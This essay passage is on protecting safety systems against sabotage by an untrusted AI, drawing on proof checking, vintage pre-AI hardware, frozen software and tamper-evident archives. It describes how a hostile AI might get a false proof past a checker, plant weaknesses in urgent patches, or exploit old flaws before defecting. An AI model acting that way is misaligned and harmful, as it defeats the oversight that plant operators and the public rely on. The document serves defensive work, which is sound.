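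The proof can come from anyone, even an untrusted AI, because a sound checker will reject it if any step is invalid. If the firmware contains a trigger, however rare, that stops the valve from closing, the requirement is false for that firmware and has no valid proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. Few companies could afford that much work for a valve controller, so writing proofs is one of the more promising jobs to give to an AI.

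The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly, so Thompson's attack could have defeated it. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein largely removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the binary matched the C code. The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly, so a processor like the one that King and colleagues altered could run a hidden program underneath a kernel with a perfect proof.

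Another approach is to prove a compiler correct once and then use it for many programs. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this with CompCert, a C compiler. When John Regehr and others tested it with random programs in 2011, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover, whereas every other compiler they tested had errors in the parts that correspond to CompCert's proved parts. But the proof is about the compiler's source code, which another compiler has to turn into a running program. Wheeler cites Wolfgang Goerigk's argument that such a proof has to extend to the compiler's own binary to rule out Thompson's attack.

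Every proof also depends on its specification. If the specification requires the valve to close within ten milliseconds but not to stay closed, firmware that reopens it a second later can still be proved correct. If someone copies a pressure limit of 6 bar from an AI-drafted procedure when the right limit is 5, the proof will confirm that the controller acts at 6. An AI can write the proof, but people should write the specification, or at least read every line of it, which is usually much less work than reading the program.

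The checker can have faults too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on the proof system used for CompCert, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Such a bug could let someone prove a false statement. Honest users seldom run into one by accident, but an AI trying to get a false proof accepted could search for one. It could also leave a step unproved and label it an assumption, which most proof systems allow, so reviewers should have the checker list every assumption the proof relies on.

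Running the proof through a second checker, written from scratch by different people, is an easy further precaution. A false proof that exploits a programming mistake in one checker will probably fail in the other, unless both contain the same mistake. A shared mistake is more likely if AI systems wrote both checkers.

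## Equipment and records made before modern AI

No AI can have planted a fault in a circuit that left the factory in 1982. An owner who uses equipment older than capable AI can therefore skip much of the checking that newer parts need. But the owner has to prove that the equipment is that old and cope with scarce spare parts and software full of old flaws.

### A warhead inspection on an Apple IIe

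Arms-control researchers have already tried this remedy against human saboteurs. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real. They could measure its radiation, but the full results would reveal secrets about its design, so researchers have tried to build a machine that takes the measurements and displays only pass or fail. The owner has to trust that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it.

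After thirty years of work, nobody had built a device for verifying nuclear warheads that both the United States and Russia would accept. Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s saw a green light that was supposed to confirm that a component was real. One of them said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

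Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe a prototype that they built around an Apple IIe home computer. The computer and its 6502 processor both date from the early 1980s. They gave two reasons for trusting such old hardware:

- **Limited capability.** Modern electronics are thousands or even millions of times more capable, so old hardware leaves very little room for a hidden switch or backdoor. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have published its complete circuit.
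- **Unforeseen purpose.** Somebody in the 1970s would have had to plant a weakness that could defeat an inspection machine nobody had yet designed, and the weakness would have had to stay undetected ever since.

King and colleagues' processor trojan needed 1,341 gates, which at a few transistors each would use about as much circuitry as the whole 6502. Yang and colleagues' trojan needed as little as one gate, so a small chip could still contain something like it. But an extra gate is much easier to find among 4,237 transistors than among billions.

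The old computer was fast enough for the job. A detector measures the energy of each gamma ray, and the 6502 sorts the results into 256 channels, then merges those into 12 broad bins. It compares the bins with a template, a measurement taken earlier from an item that both sides accept as genuine:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² ÷ *T*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the number of gamma rays in bin *i* for the new item and *T*ᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 1,000 in a bin and the new item has 1,100, that bin adds 10 to the total. Kütt and Glaser set the pass limit at 100, though real negotiators would choose their own. The machine records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes. It clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. The researchers did not test it on a warhead.

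Some parts of the machine are newer than the Apple and its 6502 processor. Kütt and Glaser designed two new cards for it, one to supply high voltage to the detector and one that uses a converter chip, the AD1674, to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. A rigged converter could send false numbers to a processor that has not been tampered with, and whoever designed or supplied these parts could have known what they were for. The program was also new, but at about 4,000 bytes it is short enough for people to check thoroughly. The researchers published the designs of both cards so that others could inspect them.

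A chip's name doesn't prove its age either, because a company still makes the 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to authenticate chips, such as comparing high-resolution X-ray images with the known circuit or dating the part directly. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that hiding a backdoor in such a simple chip would be basically impossible, and he invited others to try to defeat the machine.

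### When the suspected saboteur is an AI

The age of equipment is stronger evidence against tampering by an AI than against tampering by a government. Kütt and Glaser could say only that an old backdoor was implausible, because governments existed in the 1970s, but no AI of that period could have designed one. This reasoning also holds when the builders knew what the equipment was for. Someone who built a safety controller in 1995 might have sabotaged it, but an AI could not have.

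The equipment also does not have to be nearly as old as an Apple IIe. Synopsys released its reinforcement-learning design tool in 2020, and AI coding assistants came into common use after that. A controller from 2015 that still has its original firmware would almost certainly predate any AI capable of sabotaging it, and it could do far more than a 6502. But it might contain millions of transistors, so the owner could not check them all and would depend almost entirely on proof of the date.

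The capability argument, by contrast, also applies to equipment made this year. A new relay (a switch operated by an electric current) is simple enough to test and take apart, whatever software its manufacturer used.

### What simple equipment can do

The UK's EPR nuclear reactor design includes a modern backup that works without computers, called the Non-Computerised Safety System. In the original UK design, all the control and safety systems ran on software, using two technologies from the same company. The UK's nuclear regulator explains that this increased the risk of the same bug disabling both (ONR, 2024). Regulators elsewhere had similar concerns about the design. ONR accepted the non-computerised backup as part of the solution.

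According to EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, the backup uses hardwired circuits to shut the reactor down automatically and start some of the other safety systems. Operators then use manual controls to keep the plant stable until the computers recover. The backup has four redundant divisions, each with its own electrical supply, and the organisation that designs its power modules must not also design those of the main protection system. It does not run the reactor in normal operation, which would be far more complicated.

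The designers settled on this backup between 2008 and 2012, but a factory still had to make the equipment afterwards, so its age is weaker evidence that it is free of AI influence than the simplicity of its circuits. It also still has some connections to the computers. For example, it receives a "life signal" from one computerised system, and the resulting status helps determine whether a switch to the backup mode is allowed. A crashed computer would stop sending the signal, but a hostile one might keep sending it. EDF Energy requires that no computer fault can prevent the backup from working, and the designers may well have dealt with this case. A plant that copied the idea as a defence against AI should still check every such connection.

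Power grids can operate with even less for a while, as Ukraine's did after the 2015 cyberattack. That attack inspired two US senators to propose something similar at home, according to PubKGroup. *Senate Report 115-246* describes their bill, which would create a two-year pilot programme to evaluate defences that include "analog and nondigital control systems". Utility Dive reported that the Senate passed it in June 2019 as part of a defence bill. The pilot programme shows that lawmakers took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that analog equipment can run a modern grid.

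An electromechanical relay can disconnect an overloaded line, and an analog controller can hold a tank at a steady level. Neither can coordinate thousands of small solar and wind plants. A simple processor can do more than either device. The 6502 prototype takes measurements, runs a statistical test and makes a yes-or-no decision.

Hospitals would lose more, because a CT scanner needs a computer to turn its measurements into a picture, though staff can still write drug orders on paper and squeeze a bag by hand to help a patient breathe. Mobile networks also need computers to find each phone, but analog radios can carry speech between fixed sites without them.

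Communications also limit other services. A utility with equipment spread over a wide area may have to send its data through a telecoms carrier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance written with partners abroad, recommends treating any such carrier as untrusted and using a dedicated encryption device. That device will probably be modern, even if the relays at both ends are fifty years old.

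### The cost of keeping old equipment

A plant has to buy spare parts before they disappear from the market. Suppose it has 20 old controllers and each has a 3% chance of failing in any year. Over 20 years it should expect about 12 failures. To be 95% sure of not running out, it would need 18 spares at the start. It could need more, since equipment may fail more often as it ages and some parts, such as electrolytic capacitors, deteriorate on the shelf.

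If the plant runs out anyway, it will have to buy from whoever still has stock. A seller can print an old date on a newer chip, and scarcity makes this more profitable. A manufacturer may also offer a new version of the part, but its designers may have used AI, so the plant would have to check it like any other new chip, even if it worked perfectly. X-ray images would help less than with the 6502, because few industrial chips have a published circuit to compare the images with.

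Few people know how to repair such equipment, and they eventually retire. A younger technician might reasonably ask an AI to explain an old circuit diagram, and AI would then influence the backup system's maintenance. Repairs also often need modern tools. If a memory chip fails, the technician has to copy the old firmware onto a new chip, probably with a device connected to a laptop. Reading the new chip on a separate device and comparing its contents with the archived firmware would reveal any changes, provided the second device reads the chip accurately.

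### Old software and the flaws in it

An owner can freeze a fallback's software, meaning that nobody installs any more updates. This keeps out AI-written patches, but it also preserves every flaw that was there at the start. In 2026, AI models proved to be very good at finding such flaws:

| Software | Age of the flaw | AI that found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Claude Mythos Preview |
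| Linux kernel | 23 years | Claude Code |
| EDK II, code used in most server firmware | 18 years | Separate Google and Anthropic models |
| FFmpeg, which encodes and plays video | 16 years | Claude Mythos Preview |

Older kinds of testing had long missed these flaws. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic said that automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the problem. Those tools mostly feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to fail. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 instead reads the code, for instance by studying an earlier fix and looking for similar mistakes that nobody corrected. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, who found the Linux flaw with Claude Code, said he had never found a bug of that kind before.

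The searches were also cheap. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reported that a thousand runs, which found the OpenBSD flaw and dozens of others, cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company had an interest in making its model look impressive, but some outside evidence supports it. ProPublica obtained a recording of a meeting at Microsoft, which was hurrying to fix weaknesses the model had found. When an engineer asked whether the model had lived up to the hype, a manager said yes.

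Most of those flaws were in software whose source code the model could read. Software for old industrial controllers is often available only as binaries, which used to give it some protection because few people would bother to decipher them. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program he had written in 1986 for the Apple II, which used the same 6502 processor that Kütt and Glaser chose. The model translated the machine code into a readable form and found several faults, including a missing check for nonexistent line numbers, according to Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* (2026).

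This was a very easy case. A commenter on Slashdot said the program was about 120 bytes and the 6502 was one of the best-documented processors ever made. When another reader tried to repeat the result, the model missed the bugs and reported one that didn't exist. An unusual controller with megabytes of firmware would be much harder. But newer models are more capable, and an owner who freezes a controller for twenty years is also relying on a guess about what models will be able to do near the end of that time.

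### Whether to install the patch

In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) announced a flaw in EDK II that affects computers that start by loading their software over a network. While loading, the computer copies certain error messages into a 504-byte space without checking that they fit. A longer message overwrites the memory after that space, and an attacker can use this to run a program before the operating system and its defences have started.

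IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that one of Anthropic's models also drafted a fix, which researchers then checked. An AI wrote the FFmpeg patches too. Owners of older equipment must either install code that an AI wrote or keep a publicly known vulnerability. There is no sign that anything was wrong with these patches, but an urgent repair would be a very good opportunity for an AI that wanted to add a weakness to old software.

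Publishing a patch also makes unpatched machines less safe, since attackers can study it to learn how the flaw works. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* explains that each manufacturer still has to adapt the EDK II fix to its own firmware and distribute it, which could take months. Some manufacturers never will. According to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*, security researcher HD Moore expects the flaw to remain indefinitely in systems that no longer receive support.

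The owner may be able to avoid the choice. IlSoftware.it recommends limiting network booting where no patch is available. A backup system that can start from its own memory doesn't need network booting, and turning it off adds no new code. If the feature is necessary, a programmer who knows about the flaw can write the missing length check without seeing the AI's version. The supplier would have to provide that fix separately, because an ordinary update may combine it with hundreds of unrelated changes.

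### When isolation makes freezing reasonable

An accidental flaw is dangerous only if somebody can send the input that exploits it. To exploit the EDK II flaw, an attacker would need access to the local network when the machine starts, and would have to adapt the attack to each model and version. An attacker can't do this to a controller that has no network connection, starts from its own memory and receives only sensor readings. A planted fault could still use those readings as a trigger, but a pressure reading is a single number in a fixed range, so it carries much less information than a network message of several hundred bytes.

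Many fallbacks are not permanently isolated. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to build the ability to disconnect their vital systems in a crisis and run them that way for three months. *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* (Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026) includes advanced AI among the reasons to prepare. These systems stay connected until the crisis, so an AI could use an old flaw to get into one years before defecting. Disconnecting the system later would not remove anything the AI had installed.

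Even a disconnected system needs data from outside occasionally. Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will rely on USB drives and similar media, and that the machines they use to scan those drives for malicious code may not be getting updates. Stuxnet could spread this way. The case for freezing therefore depends on how the fallback spends its ordinary days:

| How people use the fallback | How an attacker could reach an old flaw | Sensible policy |
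|---|---|---|
| Permanently isolated, with wired sensors only | Almost no route | Freeze the software |
| Isolated, but technicians connect laptops or USB drives | Through the device they connect | Freeze it only if the connecting devices are equally well controlled |
| Connected until a crisis | Over the network, possibly for years | Install security patches after people have reviewed them |
| Always connected | Over the network at any time | Install patches promptly and be ready to rebuild the system |

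Some flaws can cause failures without an attacker, such as the counter overflow in the Boeing 787's generator controls. If a frozen controller has such a flaw, its owner should fix the flaw or find a safe workaround, however well isolated the controller is.

### Archives that AI could not have changed

Old records are cheaper to keep than old machines. A plant can archive its manuals, wiring diagrams, alarm limits and controller source code from before it used AI, along with the compiler used to build that code, for later comparison. If the archived compiler is a genuine copy, no AI could have altered it, so it could also serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's double-compiling test.

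A cryptographic hash can help the plant show that the copy is genuine. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter gives a completely different hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, a forger who tried a trillion altered files a second for the age of the universe would still have practically no chance of matching the original file's hash.

Anthropic published SHA-3 hashes of its reports on unfixed flaws to prove when it had written them, and promised to release the reports later, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse. Anyone who has a report can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If a supplier printed its firmware's hash in a 2016 manual, a match would show that an archived file is the firmware from that year.

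A hash calculated today can't show whether the file changed between 2016 and now. For an archive without an old hash, the plant needs other evidence of the date, such as a disc kept in a sealed envelope since 2016 or identical copies held by customers who had no contact with each other.

Many hashes from that period use MD5 or SHA-1. Researchers have since found ways to create two different files with the same hash under either method, which would help a dishonest author who prepared both files in advance. Altering an existing file to match an old hash is much harder, so these hashes are still useful evidence. The greater danger is that an AI changes both the file and the list of hashes, or tampers with the computer that compares them. Keeping the list on paper prevents the first, and repeating the calculation on an old computer that has never been online makes the second unlikely.

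Paper also works well for the documents themselves. An AI would need a person's help to change each copy of a printed manual, and keeping copies in several buildings makes this harder. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a secure printed copy of the isolation plan, which staff could also read if every computer were off.

Printing software is practical only if the program is small. At 3,000 characters a page, the 4,000 bytes of Kütt and Glaser's program would fill about three pages in hexadecimal, while a 25-megabyte program would fill almost 17,000. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) proposed storing the sensitive measurements on punched cards, which hold data as visible holes. Kütt and Glaser's program could also fit on 50 standard cards, at one byte per column.

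Factory-pressed CDs hold far more, and nobody can rewrite them because the data are molded into the disc. A USB stick with a write-protect switch may be less reliable if its firmware enforces the setting. Reading a disc still requires a drive with its own firmware, so it is sensible to use two drives from different manufacturers and compare the results.

An authentic record can still be out of date. If engineers replace the distillation column's relief valve in 2027, a procedure from 2018 may give the wrong pressure limit. The plant should leave the old edition unchanged and keep a separate, dated list of later changes, with the name of the person who made each calculation. Staff could then check each change without reviewing the whole procedure again.
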